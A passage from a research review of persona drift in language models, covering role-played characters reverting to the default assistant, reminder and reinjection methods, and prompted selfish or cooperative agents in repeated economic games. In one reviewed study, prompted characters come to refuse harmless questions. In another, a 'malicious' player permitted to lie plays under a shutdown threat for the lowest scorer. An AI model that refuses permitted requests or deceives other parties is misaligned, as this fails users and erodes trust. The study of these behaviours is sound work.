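Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored the models' interview answers on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). As the dialogues grew longer, the scores moved away from the character's accepted profile and closer to those of the same model without a persona.

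Refusals followed a similar course. At the start, the characters were more willing than the default to help with harmful requests, but across models and characters, refusals rose until they reached the default's level, and sometimes passed it. For example, Gemma 3 27B as Lestat answered in character when asked, with no history, how to kill someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds of interview.

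The researchers also compared wording, using software that finds sets of words typical of one group of texts but not another. With no dialogue history, Gemini playing Gaston tended to combine "Gaston" with "fights", while Gemini without a persona prompt produced phrases such as "as an AI". As the dialogues went on, the models used their characters' patterns less and the unprompted models' patterns more. The increase in unprompted patterns is the better evidence for reversion, because the models could have lost their characters' vocabulary without returning to the assistant's stock phrases.

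After the full dialogues, the software found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished prompted from unprompted answers. Using the number of patterns as the size of the gap gives a retained gap of about 0.6 after 102 rounds. This measure is crude because it doesn't account for how strong each pattern is, but it suggests that much of the persona survived.

Two results fit reversion less well. On a test of following exact formatting rules, prompted and unprompted models also converged in long goal-oriented dialogues, but there the unprompted models had got worse, so the default itself had moved. In the interviews, the characters increasingly refused harmless questions, which took them further from the default. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first explained how to stage a massacre for a television show, and later refused to. The characters seem to have regained the default model's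 caution without its ability to recognise harmless questions.

Reversion can also look like an improvement to an operator who monitors only the quality of an agent's answers. The prompted models started out worse than their unprompted copies at following general instructions, and the difference shrank as the personas faded.

### Why requests for help speed up the loss

In goal-oriented dialogues, replies had become significantly less faithful to the character by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, the drop was significant only in the last rounds. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute the difference to competing demands, since a model planning a trip to Lyon as a vampire has to fulfill the request and stay in character, while a model being interviewed only has to stay in character.

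The two kinds of dialogue still differed at equal numbers of tokens, so text length does not explain the difference. This counts against simple attention decay and fits the two theories in which content matters. An interview fills the conversation history with examples of the character talking about itself, whereas a long run of recipes and travel plans contains fewer such examples and resembles the work that the default assistant was trained for.

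However, part of the difference may arise because replies depend on the latest question. A model playing a centuries-old vampire has little reason to mention its past when asked for a recipe. When the researchers asked the same questions about the character's life after both kinds of dialogue, the answers had deteriorated by similar amounts. But in the personality interview, which also used the same questions after both, the models were closer to the default after goal-oriented dialogues. So requests for help probably do some lasting damage, but the replies within those dialogues make it look larger than it is.

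The goal-oriented result is more relevant to agents that trade or negotiate, because they spend their time on tasks and their partners rarely ask about their personas.

### Reminders and corrections

If a persona fades while its description is still in the input, an operator can try putting the description closer to the decision. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, by Leins, Haase and colleagues, compares several ways to do this across 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played a student who shows symptoms of ADHD, such as losing focus and forgetting appointments, either often or sometimes. The student told a friend, played by DeepSeek, about the school day. The student wrote 14 of the 28 turns in each conversation.

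Every four turns, all four models rated the student's latest two replies on 18 symptoms, which gave a score between 0 and 54. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first check to 7.6 at the seventh.

The researchers tried three kinds of message:

- Reinjection repeated the whole persona description.
- A reflective reminder told the student, in two fixed sentences, to remember the persona in the system prompt and to keep reflecting it.
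- A behaviour-specific instruction came from a separate monitoring model. This model received the persona, the last four turns and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its rating at the first checkpoint. It then wrote two to four sentences telling the student what to show more or less of.

The student saw the message only while writing its next reply, and the researchers then removed it from the history. They sent reinjections and reminders either on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth checkpoints, or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting value. They sent behaviour-specific instructions only after a shift of this size. With the untreated conversations, this makes six conditions.

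| Condition | Score at first checkpoint | Score at last checkpoint | Cut in the later rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder, scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Reinjection, scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Reinjection, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages describe the rate of decline after the second checkpoint, when the interventions could begin to work. From then on, students without an intervention lost 2.39 points per checkpoint, or about 12 points over the rest of the conversation. They had already lost 8 points by the second checkpoint, for a total of 20. Students with behaviour-specific instructions lost 7.7 points over the whole conversation, about 39% of what the untreated students lost. An operator who wants to preserve a persona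 would therefore do well to intervene earlier than Leins and colleagues did.

The benefit of a single message was short-lived. Under the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a reinjection and fell by 5.2 across those without one, though the second figure exaggerates the contrast because it includes the steep early decline. Dongre and colleagues' equilibrium equation also predicts a relapse after a single reminder, but in this experiment the message had disappeared, and one of the two replies in each interval with a reinjection was written while the message was visible. The rise and fall in scores would be more informative if the reminder had stayed in the history.

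Triggered messages did no better overall than scheduled ones, even though there were more of them. The trigger sent a median of four reinjections or five reminders, out of a possible five, compared with three under the fixed schedule. Untreated conversations lost about 8 points before the second checkpoint, so the threshold of 4.3 was easy to cross. A less sensitive trigger might have done better.

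The large effect of behaviour-specific instructions calls for caution. The experiment used the same 18 symptoms as the basis for the corrections and as the measure of success, so the corrections targeted the behaviours being scored. The condition also differed from the others in several ways, including the extra model and its access to recent turns. The experiment did not include a similar message without persona content. In *ContextEcho*, an exchange of about 78 tokens restored models' usual manner after long coding sessions, but on new formatting tasks a placebo without the persona text worked equally well. Some of the benefit of reinjection might come from any interruption that prompts the model to attend to its instructions.

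It is also unclear whether the students were reverting. The experiment had no unprompted student for comparison, so the retained gap can't be calculated. A return to an organised, attentive assistant would lower the symptom score. But the judges saw only the latest four turns, so the score could also fall because a student had already described the forgotten homework and moved on to something else.

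*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, supports this second reading. Five models played similar students over nine exchanges. In open conversation, the symptoms that observers could see declined. When the researchers replaced the friend with fixed questions that kept returning to lectures, group work and homework, up to 97% of this decline disappeared, so the models could still express the persona when the questions called for it.

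### Training a model to stay in character

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to keep more closely to the persona in its prompt, whereas reminders leave the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Here each output was one reply in a long conversation, and a larger model scored it on whether it fitted the persona.

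They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately for three roles: a student with a preferred way of learning, a patient in therapy and a partner for casual conversation. Before training, 82% of the student's replies fitted the persona, compared with 66% for the patient and 62% for the conversation partner. Training raised these figures to 99%, 90% and 98%, which are relative gains of 21%, 38% and 58%.

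Before training, only the patient clearly drifted. Its consistency averaged 74% in 10-line conversations and 57% in 60-line ones, while the student's stayed level and the conversation partner's rose. These averages cover whole conversations, so they understate how far the patient's consistency fell by the end. Its average over 40 lines was 64%, so if the 60-line conversations began like the 40-line ones, only about 44% of their last 20 lines fitted the persona. After training, the patient's average over 60 lines was 88%.

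Of the three roles, the patient is also the furthest from a cheerful assistant. Abdulhai and colleagues describe simulated patients with depression who are suddenly "cured" after a few turns. The problem persisted in larger models, with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B scoring 64% and 46% as patients but at least 95% in the other two roles. The amount of drift may therefore depend on how far the prompted disposition is from the model's default.

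The improvement shows that long conversations do not inevitably wear a persona away. But the reward treats every departure from the persona as a fault, even though a patient may have good reason to feel better after therapy. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. The judge also made plain mistakes, such as marking a patient with imposter syndrome as inconsistent for saying he had never learnt to own his successes. In a repeated game, a similar reward could teach a reciprocator to keep cooperating with a partner who exploits it, unless the judge treated defection as required by the disposition.

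### Towards the default or away from it

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that prompted characters drifted towards the model's default persona. In the Assistant Axis experiments, conversations about emotions or the model's own nature moved models away from that default. The first study started with prompted characters and the second with the default persona, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

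Since Lu and colleagues used no system prompt, their models began at the default and had nowhere to drift except away, just as a model that begins as a vampire has most of its room for change in the direction of the assistant. Neither design alone can reveal a general direction of drift. Combining them gives a rough picture of how the starting point and the subject of the conversation interact:

| Starting point | Requests for practical help | Personal or reflective talk |
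|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | Stays close to the default | Moves away from it |
| Prompted character | Moves towards the default early | Keeps the character for longer, then moves towards the default |

The results are more consistent within columns than within rows. Practical requests keep an assistant in its usual role and return a character to it, while personal talk favours other characters. This suggests that a model's manner depends heavily on the kind of conversation, and that the direction of drift depends on the role it started in. The lower right cell does not fully fit this explanation, since interviews about the character's own life should have sustained the persona indefinitely. The persona's late decline could reflect a weaker influence that acts regardless of subject, such as attention decay.

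Two differences between the studies weaken this comparison. Lu and colleagues used conversations of at most 15 turns and measured activations, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues used conversations of 102 rounds and mostly measured text. A proper test would put prompted and unprompted copies of one model through both kinds of conversation and apply the same measure in all four conditions.

Long coding sessions seem to break the pattern, even though they consist of practical work. In *ContextEcho*, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner. A model that denied having preferences in a fresh chat might name Python as its favourite language after a coding session. The control was meaningless filler of the same length, so the amount of text was not the cause. In a larger sample of 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement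 and weakened slightly later on, rather than growing gradually.

The disagreement may stem from different definitions of the default. On the Assistant Axis, an engineer or analyst is already close to the assistant, so a model absorbed in code does not count as having drifted. *ContextEcho* treats the cautious disclaimers of a fresh chat as the default, so a model that drops them after hours of debugging does count. Its measure is also sensitive to the choice of judge. Across the larger sample, five judge models disagreed about whether the average shift was positive, although they agreed more on which models shifted most. For a prompted social preference, the default is instead how the unprompted model plays the same game.

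That reference point may move over a long interaction. In Ko and Geiping's same-model debates, all the models started out alike, and each developed its characteristic style only gradually. The same happened when the researchers replaced the supporter and opponent roles with a neutral one, so the assigned sides were not the cause. Evidently, a model's first answer does not always show its long-run style. An agent might therefore revert to how its unprompted copy behaves in round 50 while moving further from how that copy behaved in round 1.

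### From characters to social preferences

Drift is easy to measure in a fictional character. Gaston has a catchphrase, a vocabulary and a life story, and a judge can notice when any of them goes missing. An instruction to treat trading partners fairly may not affect the agent's wording at all. If the conversational experiments have mainly tracked the loss of details like Gaston's, they reveal little about whether an agent would still split the money evenly.

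Some of their measures come closer to social preferences. The personality test includes altruism as a component of agreeableness, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues report their main results as averages over all five traits, so readers cannot tell whether the prompted characters became more or less generous. Refusal is closer to a decision, because the model either helps with a harmful request or does not. Refusal returned to the default, which suggests that reversion can affect more than style. However, developers train refusal with particular care, so the pull towards it may be much stronger than any pull towards a default gift in the dictator game.

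An agent's words and behaviour can diverge within a conversation, as they did in the ultimatum game. In the experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the simulated students completed a questionnaire about their symptoms every three exchanges, on a copy of the conversation that the researchers then discarded. These self-reports stayed stable while the visible symptoms declined.

Choices might last longer than style, for two reasons. In every round of a dictator game, the agent divides money, so the situation that the instruction covers keeps coming up, as it did in the scripted conversations that nearly eliminated the students' drift. An agent playing a vampire gets no comparable reminder when it is asked for a recipe. A yes-or-no choice, as in the prisoner's dilemma, can also stay the same even when the preference behind it weakens considerably.

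Other differences suggest that a disposition would fade faster in a market than in these conversations. A model playing the vampire Lestat in an interview gains nothing by dropping the persona, whereas a generous agent sees in every round what it gives up by being generous. Its partners may also exploit it, and their moves become part of the history. The simulated students talked to a sympathetic friend, and the fictional characters talked to a user whose messages never changed in response to theirs. An agent in a market has neither kind of partner, and conversation experiments cannot show how much faster a disposition fades under these pressures.

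Dialogue conditioning could measure part of the difference with little effort. An experimenter could give a model a selfish, fair or neutral prompt, run it through a hundred rounds of ordinary business messages, and attach the same dictator game at ten points. The gifts would provide both curves needed to calculate the retained gap. Scoring the replies around each game for style would show whether the agent's manner and its generosity fade together.

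## Repeated games with the same partners

In experiments, agents prompted to be selfish, cooperative or altruistic have played economic games of five to ten rounds with the same partners. Selfish instructions seem to hold well over that span. It is harder to tell whether cooperative ones do, because a decline in cooperation can also come from the incentives, reciprocity or another line in the same prompt.

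### Six rounds with GPT-3.5

*The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) used scripted partners and a control group, both of which a clean test needs, though it lacked other requirements. It tested three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

They gave the model one of twelve characters, such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader", with three characters for each of four dispositions (altruistic, cooperative, selfish and competitive). Three control prompts asked for no disposition. One called the model a participant in a psychology experiment, one called it a helpful assistant, and one was blank. The description came in the first user message, not in the system prompt, and the rest of the conversation followed it.

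The model played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of four scripted partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. Phelps and Russell randomly varied details such as letter case and the order of the options, and ran 32,400 games in all. In a separate experiment, the same characters played a one-off dictator game.

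| Disposition | Cooperation over six rounds of the dilemma | Share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The prompts clearly separated the groups. But Phelps and Russell analysed only the total number of cooperative moves in each game, which doesn't show their order. A selfish character that cooperated in 41% of rounds might have defected at first and then reverted to cooperating, or mixed the two from the start.

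The altruists who faced a constant defector are the most informative group, because retaliation would go against their prompt: Phelps and Russell expected altruists to cooperate whatever their partner did. With the June 2023 version of the model, altruists' odds of cooperating (cooperative moves per defection) against a constant defector were a fifth of their odds against a constant cooperator. With the November version, the odds against a constant defector were more than half of those against a constant cooperator, and altruists cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner.

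The control group also cooperated less with defectors, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was a reciprocator by default. The June altruists may have slipped back towards that default, or they may have understood altruism as conditional all along. An altruist that tolerated three defections before retaliating would look like reversion, whereas one that retaliated in round two would never have had the unconditional disposition. The researchers' program extracted the choice in every round, so a reanalysis might distinguish the two explanations.

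### Selfish and unselfish players in a trust game

In the trust game, a sender and a receiver each start with 12 points. The sender passes on 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver chooses how much to return. The sender's transfer measures trust, and the amount the receiver returns measures reciprocity.

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) ran this game through the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. The models played with a selfish persona, an unselfish persona, or no persona, which serves as the default. The study used a one-off game, a six-round game with the same partner, and a version of the six-round game that ended early if a die showed a six.

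The study's main comparison between the one-off and repeated games uses only the first round of each. It therefore measures how a model responds to the prospect of more rounds, before the prompt's effect could fade. As a selfish sender, ChatGPT-4 passed on 23% of its points in the one-off game and 35% in the six-round game. Sending more makes some sense for a selfish player, since early trust may bring later returns. Claude, also playing a selfish sender, went from 20% to 66%, but sent only 18% in the version with the die. That version lasts four rounds on average, so early trust could still have brought later returns. No consistent strategy fits all three of Claude's figures, and an experimenter who compared only two of them could mistake this inconsistency for drift.

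ChatGPT-4's default also depended on whether the game was repeated. With no persona, it returned about 32% of its points as a receiver in the one-off game and 51% in the first round of the repeated one. In the repeated game, it returned 53% with the unselfish persona, only two points above the default, and 19% with the selfish persona. A later reversion to the default would therefore be visible only with the selfish persona, as with the Llama dictators that Zhang and colleagues tested.

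In the six-round games, the amounts changed much less from round to round than among human players. The models also responded little to each other. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, a human sender raised the next transfer by about 14 points, whereas the models without a persona barely changed it or lowered it slightly. This weak reciprocity makes it less likely that the models' adaptation to each other hid a fading persona.

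Still, the six stable rounds are weak evidence of persistence, because Ou and colleagues had each model play against itself and covered five complete games in a single request. The model therefore chose for both sides, and the rounds were closer to one long answer than to six separate decisions. They also published the round-by-round results only as a chart and gave no measure of whether the personas converged.

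### Selfish and cooperative groups

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tracked behaviour from round to round. Groups of three agents, all running on the same model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large), played a public goods game for ten rounds. In each round, an agent either contributed 10 units or kept them. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided the result equally among the three agents. A line in the prompt gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, and the program sent this line again every round, together with the rules and the full history.

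The multiplier determines how much social preference a contribution requires. A contribution of 10 returns 10r/3 to each player, so the contributor loses 10 − 10r/3 and the other two gain 20r/3 between them. If the agent puts a weight w on each of the others' payoffs, it contributes once

w > (3 − r) / 2r.

The threshold falls from 0.86 at r = 1.1 to 0.25 at r = 2.0 and 0.02 at r = 2.9. At the highest multiplier, a contribution costs the contributor 0.33 units and gives the others 19.33.

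Under selfish prompts, GPT-4o never contributed, Mistral Large contributed about 1% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 2%. Disagreement between the agents' choices dropped sharply after the first round and approached zero by the end. The contribution averages appear to cover all three multipliers. If they do, the agents almost never contributed in ten rounds at r = 2.9, where even a slight return of concern for others should have produced contributions.

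The conditions strongly favoured a selfish prompt, however. Every prompt gave the agent a personality and also told it to maximise its personal payoff. The agents knew that the game had ten rounds, which removes a selfish player's reason to build up cooperation, and their history soon consisted of three players keeping their money. Every theory about the content of the history would predict a stable outcome here.

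The payoff instruction contradicted the cooperative agents' personality. Their choices stayed more varied, with some agents still contributing late in the game while others kept their money. Claude's groups remained divided the longest, and Mistral's agreed the soonest. Across the experiment, contributions started at around 40% to 60%, fell over the rounds, and collapsed near the end as the agents converged on keeping their money.

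The fall in contributions could be reversion, with the agents losing their cooperative personality. But a cooperative agent may also stop contributing because another player is taking advantage of it, which is adaptation if "cooperative" means cooperating with those who cooperate. The announced final round gives agents another reason to stop, and they might have followed the instruction to maximise payoff over the personality line. Human contributions also fall over the rounds of repeated public goods games, even though human players aren't given a personality prompt.

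Huynh and colleagues report no run without a personality, so there is no default curve from which to calculate the retained gap. The selfish groups cannot substitute for one, because if the cooperative groups end up behaving like them, both may have arrived at the same response to the incentives. The contribution curves are also averages by multiplier and language, so they do not show how far the cooperative groups alone declined.

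### How rigid a default can be

To understand how a personality line competes with a payoff instruction, it helps to know what models do when the prompt gives them no aim. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this with five current models in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, all players keep their remaining units. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

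Splitting the target equally costs each player 20 units, or 2 per round, and leaves them with 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. Paying is therefore better for the group when p is above one half. When p is zero, paying achieves nothing, because there is no disaster to prevent and nobody receives the money in the pool.

The researchers filled all six seats with copies of one model and ran ten games at each of eleven risk levels. Four of the models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) paid about 20 units at every positive risk level, while Grok 4.20 paid between 29 and 40. At zero risk, GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing, but the other four models paid about as much as they did at positive risk levels. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at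 10%.

Generosity, in the sense of putting weight on other players' payoffs, can't explain these payments at zero risk, because the others gain nothing from them. For a social preference to explain them, an agent would have to dislike being richer than the others so much that it would rather lose money. A habit of dividing any stated target equally seems more likely. The base prompt mentioned the equal split twice, but deleting these mentions did not lower any model's payments.

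In separate calls, the models could also usually identify which of two plans had the higher average payoff: paying the equal share and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. Claude was always right, Gemini was right 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. Their answers changed with the risk, but the same players' payments averaged 20.1 units at low risk and 20.3 at high risk. A very cautious player could reasonably give these answers and still make these payments. But caution does not explain the payments at zero risk, or those that Qwen and Grok made after the target was already out of reach.

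Qwen's play also shows that a model's default behavior can change suddenly, even when no prompt has given it a disposition to lose. It contributed 2 units in 99% of its decisions in the first nine rounds, but 95% of its seats contributed nothing in the last. Its groups reached the target in only 2 of 110 games, although every group would have succeeded if each seat had repeated its previous move in the last round. If the prompt had asked for generosity, this drop could easily have been mistaken for a failure of the prompt. An unprompted run would show that the default drops in the same round.

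### Telling the agent that only its own payoff matters

In another condition, Huynh and colleagues replaced loaded words such as "climate account" and "disaster" with neutral ones. They then added an opening paragraph stating that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of that paragraph. The table gives the average units paid per seat over ten rounds, with neutral wording alone and with the selfish goal added.

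| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 → 0.3 | 20.9 → 19.8 | 21.2 → 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 → 1.4 | 20.0 → 20.2 | 20.0 → 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 → 0.2 | 19.4 → 7.7 | 19.4 → 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 → 4.8 | 18.9 → 6.4 | 18.6 → 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 → 36.7 | 39.4 → 36.7 | 40.0 → 38.7 |

At 90% risk, a selfish player also benefits from paying its share if the others pay theirs, so the unchanged payments there do not mean that the models ignored the goal. At 10%, a selfish player who cares only about its average payoff would keep everything, but a strongly risk-averse one might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. The column without risk is therefore the clearest test. There, Claude and Gemini stopped paying almost entirely, Qwen paid about a quarter of its default and Grok hardly changed.

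The supplement breaks these results down by risk level but not by round, though the totals still limit how much the agents can have reverted. Claude paid an average of 0.3 units per seat over all ten rounds, and 53 of its 60 seats never paid anything. If the agents had returned to their usual 2 units in just the last round, the average would have been at least 2. The instruction must therefore have kept nearly all its influence on Claude through round ten. Gemini's average of 1.4 units is also less than one round of normal payments. Qwen's 4.8 is harder to interpret, because the agents could have paid a small amount throughout or returned to the default for two or three rounds.

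This is some of the better evidence that a prompted disposition can last for a whole game, but the test was easy. Every round was a fresh call with the selfish goal at the top, followed by the rules and at most nine short lines of history. At zero risk, the incentives also favoured selfishness, and the record of past rounds soon showed everyone keeping their money. The experiment did not include a goal that favoured the group, so part of the effect may come from giving the models any explicit aim, rather than a selfish one specifically.

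### Repeating the prompt during a game

Reinjection slowed the loss of a persona in conversation, but *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, by Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), reports what looks like the opposite result for games. The researchers ran over 3,500 games with DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-72B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B. In each game, three copies of a model played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or the stag hunt. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In the stag hunt, cooperation gives the best outcome, but only if the partner cooperates too. Before each decision, every player could send the others a message of up to 25 words.

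The researchers measured the agents' dispositions by asking them yes-or-no questions before and after the game, not by analyzing their moves. The questions came from a set that Anthropic had published and covered twelve traits. Six were prosocial, such as agreeableness, four were antisocial, such as Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and two concerned risk. A trait's score is the share of answers that match it.

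In the first of four conditions, all three players had the same system prompt, which Chang and colleagues call the default. In the second, one player had this prompt, another a benevolent version and the third a malicious version that allowed lying. The third condition used the same mixed group but repeated the system prompt before every response. In the fourth, the repeated prompt also included statements that the agent had agreed with before the game, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." These statements came from traits on which the agent had scored above 85%.

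The table shows how much the default player's antisocial scores rose or fell over the game, in percentage points, averaged over the four traits.

| Model | Same prompts | Mixed group | Mixed, prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |

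Two of the models became more antisocial in the game, and the change was larger when they played with a malicious player. Groups with and without a malicious player played the same number of rounds with the same limit on messages, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference. The partners' messages and actions probably mattered more.

Repeating the system prompt made three of the models even more antisocial. Chang and colleagues conclude that repetition is insufficient and often harmful. They attribute the change partly to attention decay, and argue that repeating the prompt does not solve this because the prompt leaves out much of the model's character, such as the agreeableness it acquired in training. Reminding the agent of such traits should therefore work better than reminding it of its instructions.

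### Did the repetition fail, or did it work?

The repeated prompt began "You are a competitive game player" and otherwise contained only instructions to read carefully and use the correct format. Reinjecting it may therefore have strengthened an assigned role at the expense of the model's prosocial default. On this reading, reinjection worked as an operator would want, and the outcome was antisocial because the assigned role was competitive.

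Qwen's results support this interpretation. Its antisocial scores rose during the game with repetition but fell without it, so there was no antisocial drift for repetition to correct. An ineffective reminder would not have changed the scores, whereas a reminder to be competitive could raise them. The rules also made clear what "competitive" meant, because the player with the highest final score won. In at least one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the rules added that the lowest scorer would be shut down. A player who wants to finish first has a reason to lower the others' payoffs, which amounts to a negative w.

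This also removes most of the conflict with the conversation experiments. Leins and colleagues measured the symptoms in their description of a student with ADHD, and these declined more slowly when they repeated the description. Chang and colleagues measured traits such as kindness, which the repeated text did not describe. In both cases, the agent may have moved towards whatever the repeated text described.

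Some evidence supports the original explanation too. Before the game, DeepSeek's default player answered much like its benevolent one, so the word "competitive" alone did not make it antisocial. The change required playing the game. A prompt might also crowd out traits that it doesn't mention, even if its wording is harmless. A third possibility is that the malicious player also received reminders and became a worse partner, and that the default player was responding to harsher treatment. Scripted partners would have ruled this out.

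Experimenters could test the two main readings by deleting the word "competitive" and repeating the rest of the prompt. If repetition raises the agent's antisocial scores because the prompt omits its kinder traits, the scores should still rise. If the competitive role is responsible, most of the effect should disappear. Chang and colleagues measured only the default player, so experimenters could also repeat the benevolent prompt and measure the benevolent player, although that prompt also starts by calling the agent competitive.

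The success of the trait reminders also calls for caution. The reminders came from the same question set as the test, and an agent that has just read that it believes in kindness will probably agree with a similar statement a moment later. A questionnaire also doesn't show how an agent plays, and its answers could be as misleading here as talk of fairness was in the ultimatum game. The only result from the games themselves is that agents with trait reminders won more often than those with plain repetition in three of the four models, but winning is a poor measure of kindness.

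The reminders would in any case not help an operator keep an agent to its prompt, because they hold the agent to its default, as does the activation capping that Lu and colleagues developed. An agent prompted to bargain hard would receive reminders to be agreeable.

### Persona and memory formats

So a single word may have determined what seemed to be a finding about repetition. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* addresses this kind of problem with an audit that changes one feature of the presentation at a time. The repeated games differ in persona format, instruction framing and memory format all at once, so it is risky to attribute a difference between their results to the disposition or the number of rounds.

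| Study | Where the disposition appears | How the agent receives the past | Comparison without a disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phelps and Russell | First user message | Growing conversation | Yes |
| Ou and colleagues | Request in a web chat | Same chat, with several games per request | Yes |
| Huynh and colleagues (public goods) | Prompt sent every round | Full history inside the prompt | No |
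| Huynh and colleagues (collective risk) | Opening of a prompt sent every round | Full history inside the prompt | Yes |
| Chang and colleagues | System prompt, sometimes repeated | Growing conversation | No, all prompts say "competitive" |

The collective-risk game illustrates how much wording can matter. Averaged over low and high risk, telling Qwen that only its own payoff mattered lowered its total by 10 units. Deleting two phrases that hinted at an equal split raised it by 16, although neither phrase was about whom to care for. Rewording the rules lowered Grok's total from 35 units to 21. The language of the prompt also mattered in the public goods game, where cooperative agents contributed up to 29 percentage points more in English than in Vietnamese, although Mistral Large contributed about the same in both.

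Wording can also change how play develops over a game, which is a bigger problem for measuring persistence. Across versions of the collective-risk prompt, the share of Qwen players that contributed nothing in the last round ranged from 41% to 100%. A researcher who tested only one version could have reported either a moderate decline or a total collapse.

The format of the history may have similar effects. In the collective-risk game, the prompt listed every past payment but not the running total, so an agent had to add up the payments to know whether the pool had reached 120. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that arithmetic errors may explain some of the payments made after the pool was full. Grok paid 13 units per seat after that point. Claude usually stopped in time, so at least one model could usually manage the sum, but printing the total might have made Grok look considerably less generous.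 A conversation format would show the agent its own earlier replies as well as the amounts, and if the history serves as evidence, the agent should imitate those replies more.

An audit of persistence would have to apply each change to both prompted and unprompted runs, because a new format can also shift the default behavior. It would also need longer games. Huynh and colleagues point out that, with human players, games of fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture the learning phase, and they plan to extend their own games to more than a hundred rounds. All the games here ended by round ten, whereas one experiment on memory runs for 500 rounds.

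## Experiments that vary memory and partners

The games with prompted dispositions lasted ten rounds at most, and the agents could see every earlier round. Other experimenters have changed how many past rounds an agent sees, or given it new partners. Past rounds can weaken the prompt's influence on an agent, and a change of partner might remove that effect. But only one of these experiments gave its agents a social disposition. The rest show how a model's default behavior responds to the same changes.

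### How much of the past an agent sees

*The Memory Curse* varied the history length in games of up to 500 rounds. Seven open models played against copies of themselves in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which both players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower claim, plus 2 points for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. Cooperation means claiming 5, even though a player whose partner claims 5 earns the most by claiming 4.

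The agents saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran each combination three times. Cooperation was lower with a history of 80 rounds than with a history of two in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the trust game, it fell by 3 percentage points for Mistral 7B and by 85 for GPT-OSS-120B. In the prisoner's dilemma, it fell from 92.1% to 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B, while five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they could see at least one past round.

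Most of the drop in GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation came while the history was still short. It cooperated 85% of the time with three rounds in view, 36% with five and 23% with ten. The cause is probably how long a defection stays in view rather than the amount of text, since ten rounds fill only about ten short lines. Clearing a defection takes two cooperative rounds with a two-round record and eighty with an eighty-round record. If the agent responds to a recorded defection by defecting, that defection is added to the record too.

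Having no history at all was usually worse. In the public goods game, six of the seven models contributed at most 11% of the time when they couldn't see past rounds. An agent that can't see its partners' last moves can't reciprocate.

### Whether the games really lasted 500 rounds

The agents' prompt gave the chance of another round as 99%. One passage in the paper suggests that the games actually continued with this probability after each round, up to a maximum of 500. This would considerably change the meaning of the results, because the average game would have lasted 99 rounds, fewer than half would have lasted long enough to fill an eighty-round history, and only about five of the 756 games would have reached round 500.

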